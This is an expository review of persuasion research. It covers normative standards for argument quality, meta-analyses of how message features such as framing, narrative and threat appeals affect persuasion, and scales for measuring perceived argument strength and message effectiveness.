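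| Answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, about probability | 54.83% | 35.31% |
| Favourable, about desirability | 34.84% | 36.10% |
| All favourable answers | 89.66% | 71.41% |
| Unfavourable, about probability | 2.99% | 14.58% |
| Unfavourable, about desirability | 0.00% | 10.73% |

The strong arguments were better on both criteria, and the gap in favourable answers came entirely from the questions about probability. The article doesn't report how often the two judges agreed, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But the difference is large, and if it is real, Areni and Lutz's participants overlooked faults in the arguments.

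Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues then tested in an experiment whether such faults affect persuasion. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a plan for an oral final exam, either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. All the texts promised better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version had one fault in the evidence for each benefit. It mentioned that the university where grades had risen by 34% had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Its evidence that teaching had improved came from a teacher, while the strong version cited the Ministry of Education. Its evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

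None of this made a measurable difference to the students' attitudes or to how many favourable and unfavourable thoughts they listed, even when the exam was coming to their own university. The null result for attitudes is weak evidence because, with 30 people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the typical effect of changing the form of a message. The content of the listed thoughts is more informative, since only two of the 302 favourable and unfavourable thoughts mentioned the faults. Some students may have noticed the tutorials without writing about them, but if many had noticed, there would probably have been more than two comments.

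*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, 2006) reports a later experiment that varied both criteria. Texts with more desirable consequences persuaded people more, but better support for the probability of those consequences made no difference. Neither result depended on how much the issue affected the readers. This is hard to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people with more at stake will be more sensitive to argument quality. Hustinx and colleagues suggest that faults in probability are harder to see. Readers can tell whether higher salaries are attractive by consulting their own wishes, but to judge whether an exam would raise salaries, they have to think of other possible causes.

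Untrained readers can tell good support from bad in at least some cases. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) asked 235 people with no training in argumentation how far they accepted 30 claims. Each claim was supported by an analogy, an authority or a further consequence, and some of these arguments broke a rule for their type of argument. People accepted claims less after most, but not all, of these violations. The claims were all about whether a consequence was desirable, so the experiment didn't test whether readers can spot bad reasoning about how probable a consequence is. On probability, Hornikx and colleagues cite several experiments in which better evidence increased agreement, though by less than a more desirable consequence did.

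Readers may also notice more about an argument when someone asks them to judge it. When Hornikx and colleagues' participants rated arguments, the quality of the evidence affected their scores at least as much as desirability did. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed lay people about why one argument was stronger than another, and their answers drew on general criteria from informal logic. People who know these criteria don't necessarily apply them while reading a newspaper, and they may apply them more strictly to arguments for conclusions they dislike.

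### Do better arguments persuade more?

In the cultural centre experiment, the better argument was more persuasive in one comparison. The 324 participants were more likely to believe that the centre would make a profit after reading about the 27 other centres than after reading about Groningen. But the type of argument explained only about 3% of the variation in their answers. The causal argument was no more persuasive than the Groningen example, although participants rated it as stronger.

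In 13 of 19 earlier experiments that Baesler and Burgoon collected in 1994, a single example persuaded people more than statistics did, although a critic would usually prefer the statistics. The examples tended to be vivid anecdotes and the statistics dry. When Baesler and Burgoon made both equally vivid, the statistics were more persuasive. The weaker arguments in the earlier experiments may therefore have persuaded people because of their style.

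O'Keefe took a broader approach to the question in 2002. Most persuasion experiments don't vary argument quality in the sense used here, but many vary practices that argumentation theorists expect of a responsible arguer, such as stating the conclusion openly and answering objections. O'Keefe's meta-analyses compare messages that follow these practices with messages that don't. A positive *r* means that the practice increased persuasion.

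| Practice | Experiments | Average effect (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the overall conclusion | 17 | 0.10 |
| Making the conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refuting opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

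On average, stating the conclusion doesn't seem to annoy people, and spelling out the reasoning doesn't seem to give them more to attack, though an advocate might worry about both. The only practice in the table that reduces persuasion is mentioning objections without answering them, and O'Keefe doesn't count that as meeting the duty to defend one's view.

The effects are small and come from good conduct in arguing, which is easier for experimenters to vary than good reasoning. A message can state its conclusion, name its sources and answer its critics while relying on a poor study. O'Keefe warns that naming a dubious source might not help, since the sources in these experiments were mostly of high quality. The meta-analyses are good evidence that being explicit usually doesn't make an honest arguer less persuasive, but much weaker evidence that the side with the better reasons will win.

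O'Keefe also considers a fourth expectation, that people should examine arguments carefully. Persuaders' interests diverge here because only those with good arguments benefit from scrutiny. The evidence for this comes largely from the elaboration likelihood experiments, so it has the same problem of relying on pretests to determine which arguments were good.

### When good practice costs persuasion

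Four years later, O'Keefe's *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) collected cases in which the two goals conflict. Patients look more favourably on an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. The two descriptions contain the same information, so on the Bayesian account they should change beliefs by the same amount. Any difference in their effect comes from the wording, and a surgeon who picks the more persuasive description gains influence that the evidence doesn't justify. O'Keefe notes that there was little evidence on whether giving both figures, which seems the obvious remedy, cancels the effect.

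Smoking is a harder case, because the accurate message may be less persuasive. O'Keefe cites studies in which people overestimated the dangers of smoking, and those who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke. In the formula, their *b* for lung disease is too high. A campaign that corrected it would give people a better basis for deciding, but might also lead more of them to smoke. The evidence is a correlation between beliefs and behaviour, so correcting the belief might not have this effect. A health service would still have to decide whether to correct the error or only avoid repeating it.

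O'Keefe's last example is about side effects. People who want to exercise but think they can't are more likely to respond to a message that tells them they can than to another list of benefits. The same message may imply that people in poor health are solely to blame for it. The argument could satisfactorily answer every critical question about whether exercise is possible and worthwhile, and still do harm that would not be measured under any of the three standards.

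### Writing messages from criteria

*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* proposes that experimenters write strong and weak arguments from criteria rather than choose them by pretest. In messages used by Hornikx and colleagues, for example, a protocol for recognising child abuse was said to reduce the risk of long-term damage by either 83% or 7%, and a plan for group workspaces at Leiden University was supported by better results at either the University of Amsterdam or a high school in Doetinchem. Anyone can see how the versions differ, and another researcher can make the same change to a different message.

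This method avoids the circularity that O'Keefe criticised. The Nijmegen arguments differed in quality by a standard independent of the students' reactions, so their failure to persuade is a finding about the students. The usual procedure would probably have excluded those arguments before any experiment, because the two versions evoked much the same thoughts.

Such differences are small, so experiments need far more participants than the 60 in the Nijmegen study. They also need many different arguments, since a result from one pair of texts may depend on how those texts happen to be worded.

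### Whose values?

All three standards require the critic to supply some missing information, and the obvious source is the audience. Whether a consequence is desirable depends on who is judging it. Students may value a higher starting salary at +3, but an employer who has to pay it may not. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) argues that many studies of how different kinds of people respond to different appeals are really about what those people value. One example is research on whether people who carefully manage the impression they make respond differently to advertisements about image and advertisements about product quality. Judgments under the Bayesian standard can also vary with the audience, because readers can start from different probabilities and trust different sources.

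For this reason, some philosophers include the audience in their definition of a good argument. Korb (2003) reports Charles Hamblin's objection that standards based only on true premises and sound inference ignore how an argument relates to the people it addresses. For Hamblin, a good argument persuades us of its conclusion, so it needs premises that we accept. Taken literally, this makes an argument's quality depend on its audience, and we can no longer ask whether good arguments persuade, because they do so by definition.

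A critic can take account of an audience's values without going that far. Students have views about what they want from a degree before they read a message, and a critic can find out what those are without knowing how the students reacted to it. The critic can then judge that "for people who care about their salary and have no reason to distrust this source, this is a good argument". That judgement depends on the audience but not on whether the argument worked.

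Values also matter less for some faults than for others. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that critics can at least identify objectively bad arguments, and offer eight criteria for doing so. For example, the tutorials at the university in the Nijmegen students' example weaken the evidence that the exam raised grades, whether or not the reader cares about grades. Most remaining disputes will be about how good a consequence is and how far to trust a source, so critics should record the values and assumptions behind their scores. Two critics who disagree about the exam can then find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about what students want.

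## Which message features change minds, and by how much?

Experimenters have varied many features of messages that have little to do with how good the reasons are, such as telling a story, making a joke or reminding readers that they can say no. Writers can copy these features, so the results ought to be more useful to them than the finding that "strong" arguments persuade. But most of these choices make a small difference on average, and nearly all can backfire.

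### The features researchers have tested

The table sorts the main features into seven groups. The examples are invented and apply to the organ donation letters from the first section.

| Group | Choices researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and sourcing | More or less evidence, source named or not, statistics or a single case | Citing three hospital studies instead of one |
| Framing | Benefits of acting or costs of not acting | "If you register, someone may live" or "If you don't, someone may die" |
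| Narrative and vividness | Story or plain exposition, vivid or dry wording, picture or none | Telling Maya's story instead of describing the waiting list |
| Emotional appeal | Strong or mild threat, humour or none, guilt or none | Describing a death on the waiting list in frightening detail |
| Style and delivery | Metaphor or literal wording, intense or mild language, fast or slow speech | Calling the register "a lifeline" |
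| Sidedness and explicitness | Opposing arguments mentioned or not, conclusion stated or left to the reader | Raising the worry that doctors try less hard to save donors |
| Request wording | A phrase that makes the request easier to accept, or no such phrase | "But you are free to say no" |

The groups overlap. Maya's story, for example, is a narrative, identifies a patient and may upset readers. Some features also affect argument quality, since more evidence usually makes a claim more probable.

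### Thirty choices compared

O'Keefe and Hoeken gathered 30 meta-analyses, each about a different choice between two versions of a message. Each had to include at least ten comparisons and measure a belief, attitude, intention or behaviour as the outcome. Together they covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The table gives ten of the results. A positive *r* means the version named first persuaded people more.

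| Choice | Comparisons | Average effect (*r*) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided message | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Gain or loss framing | 165 | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Narrative or non-narrative | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Metaphorical or literal | 91 | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
| Strong or weak threat appeal | 48 | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
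| Humorous or not | 58 | 0.119 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| "But you are free" or no such phrase | 42 | 0.175 | −0.008 to 0.346 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe or reframe only | 14 | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

The median of all 30 averages is about *r* = 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that if persuasiveness were scored like IQ, this would be a difference of three points. The true figure may be lower, because studies that find small differences are less likely to be published and therefore less likely to be included in a meta-analysis.

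The choice between gain and loss framing hardly matters on average, although it is one of the most heavily studied. Across 165 comparisons with 50,780 people, the average difference is 0.016, which chance could explain. Two-sided messages also have an average effect of nearly zero, but that average combines two kinds of message. As the previous section reported, messages that refute the other side do slightly better than one-sided ones, and messages that only mention it do slightly worse.

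The wording of requests has larger effects than most other groups of message features. In the "disrupt-then-reframe" technique, a seller might say that a pack of cards costs "300 pennies", then add "that's three dollars, it's a bargain". Telling people that even a penny would help has an average effect of 0.222, and improving an offer before the customer has answered ("that's not all") has an average effect of 0.158. However, these techniques are meant to get people to comply with a request, and someone who gives a penny may not think any better of the charity.

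The amount of evidence has the second-largest average of the thirty. People may have assessed the evidence, or a longer list of facts may simply have looked impressive. Petty and colleagues raised the second possibility as an objection to the experiment that compared six arguments with two.

### Reading a prediction interval

Across the 34 comparisons of narrative and non-narrative messages, the average effect is 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.105), so stories probably have a small advantage on average. But a health service choosing between letters A and B needs to know how one particular story will do against one particular alternative. For this it needs the prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of similar future studies. For stories, that interval runs from −0.107 to 0.237.

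The usual formula is

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE, the standard error, is the uncertainty about the average. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects, or how much they vary from study to study. The multiplier *t* is about 2.04 here. The published figures for stories imply an SE of about 0.02 and a τ of about 0.08, so the interval is roughly 0.067 ± 2.04 × √(0.08² + 0.02²), or −0.10 to 0.24.

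Nearly all of that width comes from τ. More experiments would reduce the SE and narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would stay almost as wide, because the true effect of stories varies from case to case. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a story will persuade less than the plain version about one time in five.

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval contains both positive and negative values. The interval for threat appeals is so wide that a more frightening message could do much better or much worse than a milder one. Even the interval for strong arguments extends below zero, although researchers usually choose such arguments because they did well in a pretest. That interval is based on only 13 comparisons, so its limits are uncertain.

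The two exceptions are the amount of evidence and disrupt-then-reframe. The interval for disrupt-then-reframe is very narrow, but its studies averaged only 79 participants. Studies that small make it hard to distinguish real variation from chance, so the technique may be less dependable than it looks.

When effects vary this much, sound studies will often contradict each other. Small samples make this more common. An experiment needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, and the median study in the review had 161. Partly for these reasons, *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* recommends basing advice to writers on replicated randomised trials, and on the size of the effects rather than their statistical significance.

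### Two messages can differ little and both work

All these figures measure relative persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded experiments that measured absolute persuasiveness, the difference between a message and no message. A figure can therefore be small even when both messages work, as with letters A and B in the invented trial.

Researchers have tested stories against other messages and against no message. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of the second kind of test, in which stories had average effects of 0.17 on beliefs, 0.19 on attitudes and 0.17 on intentions. These effects are more than twice the advantage of stories over other messages. A plain message would probably have achieved much of the same effect, although the two comparisons come from meta-analyses of different experiments.

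Absolute effects can be small too. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* pooled experiments that tried to get people to eat less meat. Appeals to the environment had an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, appeals to health 0.08 and appeals to animal welfare 0.03. A campaigner who knew only that the three appeals had similar effects could not tell whether those effects were large or small.

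O'Keefe and Hoeken knew of no direct evidence on whether the small advantages of several message features add up when a writer combines them, for example by telling a vivid story with plenty of evidence and reminding readers that they are free to refuse. Combinations of other methods of changing behaviour have sometimes worked better than a single method, sometimes worse and sometimes equally well.

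### Do the effects depend on the circumstances?

These averages could hide large effects, because stories, for example, might work very well for some audiences or topics and badly for others. Researchers call a circumstance that changes the size of an effect a moderator. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for moderators by repeating their calculations on subsets of the studies, such as those on stories in print, or on satirical humour aimed at people with little stake in the issue.

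| | All studies | One condition | Two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages calculated | 30 | 93 | 214 |
| Median average effect (*r*) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median of the largest average for each choice | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Prediction intervals with both signs | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The second row is not very informative, because the effects in different subsets tend to average out to the overall effect, so the largest averages are a better test. The effect of a choice was typically only 0.06 above its overall average under the most favourable single condition, and 0.07 above it under the most favourable pair. Effects were also less consistent under the conditions where they were largest. For stories in print, the average effect was 0.055, but the prediction interval extended down to −0.127.

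However, only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine one condition, and only nine had enough for two. Analysts also examined conditions that were easy to code from published reports, which may not be the ones that matter. For instance, researchers first proposed that loss framing suits messages about detecting disease and gain framing suits messages about preventing it. Others later suggested that the important difference is how risky the behaviour seems to the person, which few reports record. The review is good evidence against simple rules such as "use stories in print", but a subtler rule might still work.

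In *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman report five preregistered studies, with over 11,000 people from 11 participant panels, in which the effects of text-based interventions varied widely between settings. To explain this variation, they propose measuring reader traits that experimenters usually ignore, including attentiveness and experience. Even if these traits do explain it, a campaigner would need to know how attentive the audience will be before using them to choose a message.

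The apparent effect of a message feature can also disappear on closer analysis. *When guilt works*, a meta-analysis of attempts to influence people through guilt, found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for attempts that used a narrative and 0.15 for the rest. This advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for other differences between the studies, such as their subject and whether they used images.

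Xu and colleagues tested the same two messages on different audiences. One was a story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other made the same case without characters or a plot. Among members of the public who had opposed the childcare policies, the story increased support more than the plain message did. Among state legislators, it reduced intention to campaign for the policies, apparently because of Republicans who were already opposed. This isn't a strict reversal, because support and campaigning are different outcomes. But when the researchers measured absorption with the same questions each time, one sample of the public found the story less absorbing than the plain message and another found it more absorbing.

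### One kind of argument behind many features

Several of these features may work the same way. In *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, O'Keefe argues that many of the contrasts researchers study under other names are variations on the argument from consequences. These variations change how good or bad a consequence seems to the audience.

O'Keefe argues that people are more persuaded by the promise of something they want. For example, American audiences respond better to an advertisement saying that a watch will help them stand out, and Chinese audiences to one saying that it will help them fit in. Researchers have treated this as a finding about culture, but O'Keefe's explanation is simpler. It also covers an experiment on diabetes screening, in which people who think mostly about the near future preferred a message with immediate benefits and delayed drawbacks,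 while people who think further ahead preferred the reverse. Threat appeals follow the same pattern, except that they describe the bad consequences of not acting. Gain-framed messages describe the good consequences of acting, and loss-framed messages describe the bad consequences of not acting.

O'Keefe says that perhaps the best-supported generalisation about persuasion is that messages persuade better when they describe more desirable consequences. Yet the effects in the 2021 review are modest. Adapting a message to cultural values has an average effect of 0.073 (prediction interval −0.223 to 0.357), and making a threat more severe has an average effect of 0.116. The principle may be true but hard to apply, because a writer who knows only a reader's nationality has to guess what that reader wants.

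The explanation is also easy to fit to results after the fact, because whenever an audience prefers one appeal, a researcher can say that the audience must have valued its consequence more. A proper test would measure people's values before they read the messages. In one experiment that O'Keefe discusses, one version of a message said that an after-school programme would help more children succeed, and another said that it would prevent more children from failing. People tended to prefer the version that matched their own focus on achieving success or avoiding failure. The two versions promise nearly the same thing, so O'Keefe's account works here only if people value an outcome differently depending on how it is described.

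In 2010 O'Keefe noted that researchers had paid less attention to how likely a consequence is than to how desirable it is. The later review suggests that likelihood matters at least as much. Describing people as more vulnerable to a threat has an average effect of 0.159, and describing the recommended action as more effective has an average effect of 0.198. Both are larger than the effect of severity, though the confidence intervals overlap. These results need not conflict with the Nijmegen experiment, where students missed faults in the evidence that an exam would raise grades. Threat appeals can state outright how likely the harm is, whereas the students had to work out for themselves what the evidence proved.

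### Messages of the same type vary widely

A label such as "metaphor" or "appeal to expertise" covers very different texts. Blumenau and Lauderdale measured these differences in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2021). They wrote 336 arguments, using each of 14 types of rhetoric for and against 12 British policies, and asked 3,317 people which argument in a pair was more persuasive, which is a measure of perceived quality. In a second experiment, the arguments that people had picked also tended to change attitudes more.

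In Blumenau and Lauderdale's study, appeals to expertise were the most persuasive on average, and personal attacks and metaphors the least. But persuasiveness varied far more among arguments of the same type than between types. A comparison of Britain with other countries was one of the most persuasive arguments in the study when the subject was nationalising the railways, and one of the weakest when it was closing large shops on Boxing Day. An experimenter who had tested only one of these subjects would have reached the wrong conclusion about country comparisons in general. Blumenau and Lauderdale add that the personal attacks they tested may have been badly written, and that metaphors may work better when spoken.

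*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested the actual effect of 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people. The archive was complete, so unpublished failures could not distort the results. On a 100-point scale of how likely people were to vote for a candidate, the average advertisement moved viewers by 2.3 points in the 2018 elections for Congress and state offices, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 elections and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential election. These effects were measured straight after viewing, against a group that saw an unrelated message.

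The advertisements also differed in how persuasive they were. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects some of the published figures, the standard deviation of their true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races. In 2018, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average would have moved viewers by about 3.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the average advertisement.

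Campaigns could not have identified the more persuasive advertisements from their features. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features such as tone, messenger and the facts it gave. In the corrected figures, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that went with larger effects in 2018 generally did not in 2020. The campaigns had not assigned these features at random, so the associations that did appear may have had other causes.

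A newer study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, also compared types of appeal, including source credibility, social norms and logical inference. The types differed overall, but no single type significantly predicted the size of an advertisement's effect.

A campaign with several finished drafts therefore has more to gain from testing them than from following a list of recommended features. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign would win the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on these tests. They assume that advertisements that do better in a survey keep the same proportional advantage when voters see them at home.

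## How is perceived quality measured?

Researchers often ask people to rate drafts of a message because testing every draft in an experiment is often impractical. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019) give some of the reasons in *Can I Influence You?*. To find out whether a message improves diets, researchers may have to rely on food diaries, which are tedious to keep and often wrong. Testing a message about studying harder may seem unfair to the students who don't receive it.

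Researchers measure perceived quality by asking people for ratings, but they have no standard set of questions. Thomas and colleagues collected 60 rating items from 15 papers, most of which did not explain how the researchers had built or checked their scale. Some items were about whether a message was logical, and others were about whether people enjoyed using a piece of software. Researchers have examined a few scales more closely, including one for arguments and one for whole messages.

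### Nine items about an argument

*A Measure of Perceived Argument Strength* (Zhao, Strasser and colleagues, 2011) proposed a nine-item scale as an alternative to thought listing, which is slow and depends on the judgement of whoever sorts the thoughts. The items below come from the Office on Smoking and Health's *Guidance on Smoking Images in Counter-Marketing Ads* (2014), a US government advice sheet, with organ donation filled in as the behaviour. The example statement is "One donor can help several patients."

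| | Item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The statement is a reason for registering that is believable | Belief |
| 2 | The statement is a reason for registering that is convincing | Overall force |
| 3 | The statement gives a reason for registering that is important to me | Personal importance |
| 4 | The statement helped me feel confident about how best to register | Confidence to act |
| 5 | The statement would help my friends register | Effect on other people |
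| 6 | The statement put thoughts in my mind about wanting to register | Favourable thoughts |
| 7 | The statement put thoughts in my mind about not wanting to register | Unfavourable thoughts (scored in reverse) |
| 8 | Overall, how much do you agree or disagree with the statement? | Agreement |
| 9 | Is the reason the statement gave for registering a strong or weak reason? | Overall strength |

Items 1 and 3 resemble the critic's two criteria, probability and desirability, but here the reader judges them. Items 6 and 7 replace thought listing with two quick questions. Other items measure quality less well. A reader can fully agree that one donor helps several patients without seeing that as a reason to register. The statement also doesn't explain how to register, so it could score badly on item 4 even if it is a good argument.

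Researchers usually check whether items belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r* with one another, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha values above about 0.8 are usually considered good. Hornikx and colleagues used eight of the nine items and got an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.46. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.72. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items cover rather different things, as the items in this scale do.

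Zhao and colleagues tested the scale on anti-smoking and anti-drug advertisements. The scores correlated highly with the results of thought listing, and *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* cites this as evidence that the scale is sound. The correlation is good evidence that the scale can replace thought listing, which is more laborious. But both methods measure an audience's reactions, so the correlation doesn't show that either can identify good reasons.

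People rate a single sentence that sums up the message's core argument. For anti-drug advertisements, research assistants and faculty members separately described the argument in each advertisement, including anything the pictures conveyed. The researchers then compared the descriptions and settled on a final version. This procedure separates the argument from the acting and the music, which may account for much of an advertisement's persuasiveness. The core argument of letter B might be "If you register, a child may live," which would leave out Maya, her seven months of waiting and the night the hospital rang.

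Measuring the argument separately is useful when a campaigner suspects that another part of the message will do harm. The Office on Smoking and Health warns that showing cigarettes in an anti-smoking advertisement can trigger cravings. It recommends testing whether the argument is strong enough to make up for that.

### Judging the message or its effect on you

Perceived message effectiveness covers the whole message, and researchers ask about it in two ways. *Message perceptions* are judgements about the message itself, such as "This is convincing." *Effects perceptions* are people's judgements about what the message does to them, such as "This makes me want to stop."

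Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, compared the two kinds of scale among 703 American smokers. For three weeks, the smokers carried packs with labels about either toxic chemicals in smoke or the proper disposal of cigarette butts. At their last visit, they rated the labels on both kinds of scale.

The message perceptions scale had six items on whether the message was worth remembering, attention-grabbing, powerful, informative, meaningful and convincing. For effects perceptions, Baig and colleagues used a three-item scale from the University of North Carolina (UNC). Smokers rate how far they agree that the message puts them off smoking, makes smoking seem unpleasant and worries them about what smoking does to their health.

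The UNC scale had a reliability of 0.90, measured with a statistic similar to Cronbach's alpha. For a three-item scale, that implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between items, so smokers tended to answer all three similarly.

Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.82, so they shared about two-thirds of their variation (0.82² = 0.67). Smokers who called a label powerful usually also said it put them off smoking. But a statistical model with two separate judgements fitted the answers better than a model with one.

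Baig and colleagues then looked at what each scale measured that the other did not. Among smokers with similar effects perceptions, those with higher message perceptions had paid more attention to the labels. Among smokers with similar message perceptions, those with higher effects perceptions thought more about the harms of smoking, had stronger intentions to quit and were more likely to report a recent attempt. Oddly, higher message perceptions were associated with slightly weaker intentions to quit, but Baig and colleagues suspect this is a by-product of separating two such similar scores.

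Effects perceptions may be more closely related to behaviour because the items mention it. Attitude researchers have long held that a question predicts an action better when it is about that specific action. But the smokers answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who already planned to quit could easily agree that a label discouraged them from smoking, even if it had changed nothing. Effects perceptions may therefore partly measure how ready people were to change before they saw the message.

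*Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* reports the same two kinds of judgement among Australian drinkers, although the message perception items had an alpha of only 0.60. The scale that Thomas and colleagues developed from their 60 items has a similar division, with separate parts for the message ("accurate", "trustworthy"), the rater's own behaviour and attitudes, and the message's potential to influence "users" in general.

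The UNC items are about giving something up, so they are awkward for messages that encourage people to act. In *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students*, students said whether a message "discourages me from not engaging in bystander intervention" (stepping in to help someone at risk). Alpha ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 across the messages, and the double negative may have confused some students. A health service that wants organ donors would do better to ask whether a letter makes people want to register.

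### What else affects a rating

People tend to give higher ratings to arguments for conclusions they already accept. Edwards (1996) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence on both sides and ended up further apart in their views. Edwards traces this to a more basic finding that supporters judged the arguments for the death penalty more convincing. Such judgements can be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for a belief has some grounds to trust a study that agrees with it. But they make ratings hard to interpret. Nearly all Americans support organ donation, so an American panel would probably rate almost any letter in favour of it generously.

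Ratings also depend on who seems to be making the argument. In a 2001 experiment by Ziegler and Diehl, readers generally rated strong arguments well above weak ones, except when the author was neither likable nor an expert. Argument quality can also affect how people judge the author. In the exam experiment at Missouri, students thought the author was better qualified after hearing strong arguments.

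In a recent experiment with 395 students, those with more at stake rated arguments higher on a scale of perceived argument strength. The elaboration likelihood model instead predicts that having more at stake makes readers more impressed by strong arguments and less impressed by weak ones. The scale may explain part of the result, because people to whom an issue matters are more likely to agree that a reason is "important to me", whatever they think of the reasoning.

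The students' mood had a less direct influence. Arguments that appealed to positive emotions scored higher than neutral ones or those that appealed to negative emotions, but anti-drug advertising shows the reverse. When 3,608 American school students rated 30 anti-drug advertisements, negative emotion correlated strongly with higher ratings for effectiveness (*r* = 0.87), while positive emotion correlated more weakly with lower ratings (*r* = −0.35). Another study found that how convincing anti-drug messages seemed was related to how strongly they aroused people, rather than to whether the feeling was pleasant. Some people who call a message convincing may mostly mean that it stirred them.

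Asking whether a message is "effective" also doesn't specify whom it is supposed to affect. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, studied whom raters have in mind, in samples of 155 students and 100 community members. Most thought of more than one person or group, and their choices varied with the message. Those who thought of more people or groups gave higher ratings. Perhaps the more people a rater considers, the easier it is to think of someone the message would work on.

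Some scales combine several audiences in one score. Hall (2017) used six questions about warnings on cigarette packs: two about the smoker answering, two about other smokers and two about non-smokers. Answers to the six questions were fairly consistent (alpha = 0.90), but a middling score could still come from a smoker who was unmoved and expected the warning to work on everybody else.

### Ratings under time pressure

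To answer any of these scales, people have to stop and consider the message, which few would do with a leaflet that came through the door. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people have an immediate, intuitive sense of how strong an argument is, and that later thinking often serves to confirm it. Hornikx and colleagues tested whether a measure of this first impression would predict agreement better than the perceived argument strength scale. They used the 24 policy proposals described in the first section, with arguments that varied in desirability and probability.

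Each of the 121 participants said how far they agreed with eight of the proposals. They then had 100 seconds to judge the arguments for another eight, pressing one key for "strong" and another for "weak". Finally, they rated the arguments for the last eight on the perceived argument strength scale, without the item about friends. The agreement questions came first so that practice in criticising arguments wouldn't affect those answers.

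Participants rated the better arguments higher with both methods. Under time pressure, they judged 63% of the arguments with more desirable consequences to be strong, compared with 53% of the others. For arguments with better and worse evidence, the figures were 61% and 54%. On the explicit scale, arguments with more desirable consequences scored 4.22 out of 7, compared with 4.00 for the others, and better evidence also raised the scores.

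Only the explicit ratings were related to agreement, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation for the quick judgements was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of judgement weren't related to each other either.

One reason for the difference is that the timed task was crude. A single key press records much less than eight answers on a seven-point scale. Participants had about 12 seconds to read some 33 words and decide, and they rated how well they had been able to read the arguments at an average of only 4.5 out of 7. Hornikx and colleagues suggest adjusting the time limit to each person's reading speed, or replacing the two keys with a row of emoji. A better test might still show that first impressions matter.

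The explicit scale also had an advantage that has little to do with judging arguments. It includes the item on how much the reader agrees with the statement, and Hornikx and colleagues used almost the same question to measure agreement with the proposals. Someone who opposed a skate park could still call the argument for it strong in the timed task, but their opposition could lower the score they gave it on the explicit scale.

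The correlation of 0.77 also does not show that the better versions of the arguments won more agreement. The reported significance levels imply that Hornikx and colleagues calculated it across the 24 proposals, after averaging the four versions of each argument. Averaging removes the differences in quality that they had built into the versions. The correlation may therefore only reflect how popular the proposals were, as the first section noted.

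### Interpreting a single score

In the invented trial, 300 readers gave letter B an average of 5.5 out of 7. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error would be about 0.17 points, so the health service could be confident that similar readers would also rate the letter highly. With five readers, the margin would be more than a point.

The score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because raters may score everything highly. In the study of anti-drug advertisements, some students watched and rated a television programme unrelated to drugs. Sixteen of the 30 advertisements scored significantly higher than the programme, but six scored significantly lower. Without this baseline, a campaigner might have thought those six were average.

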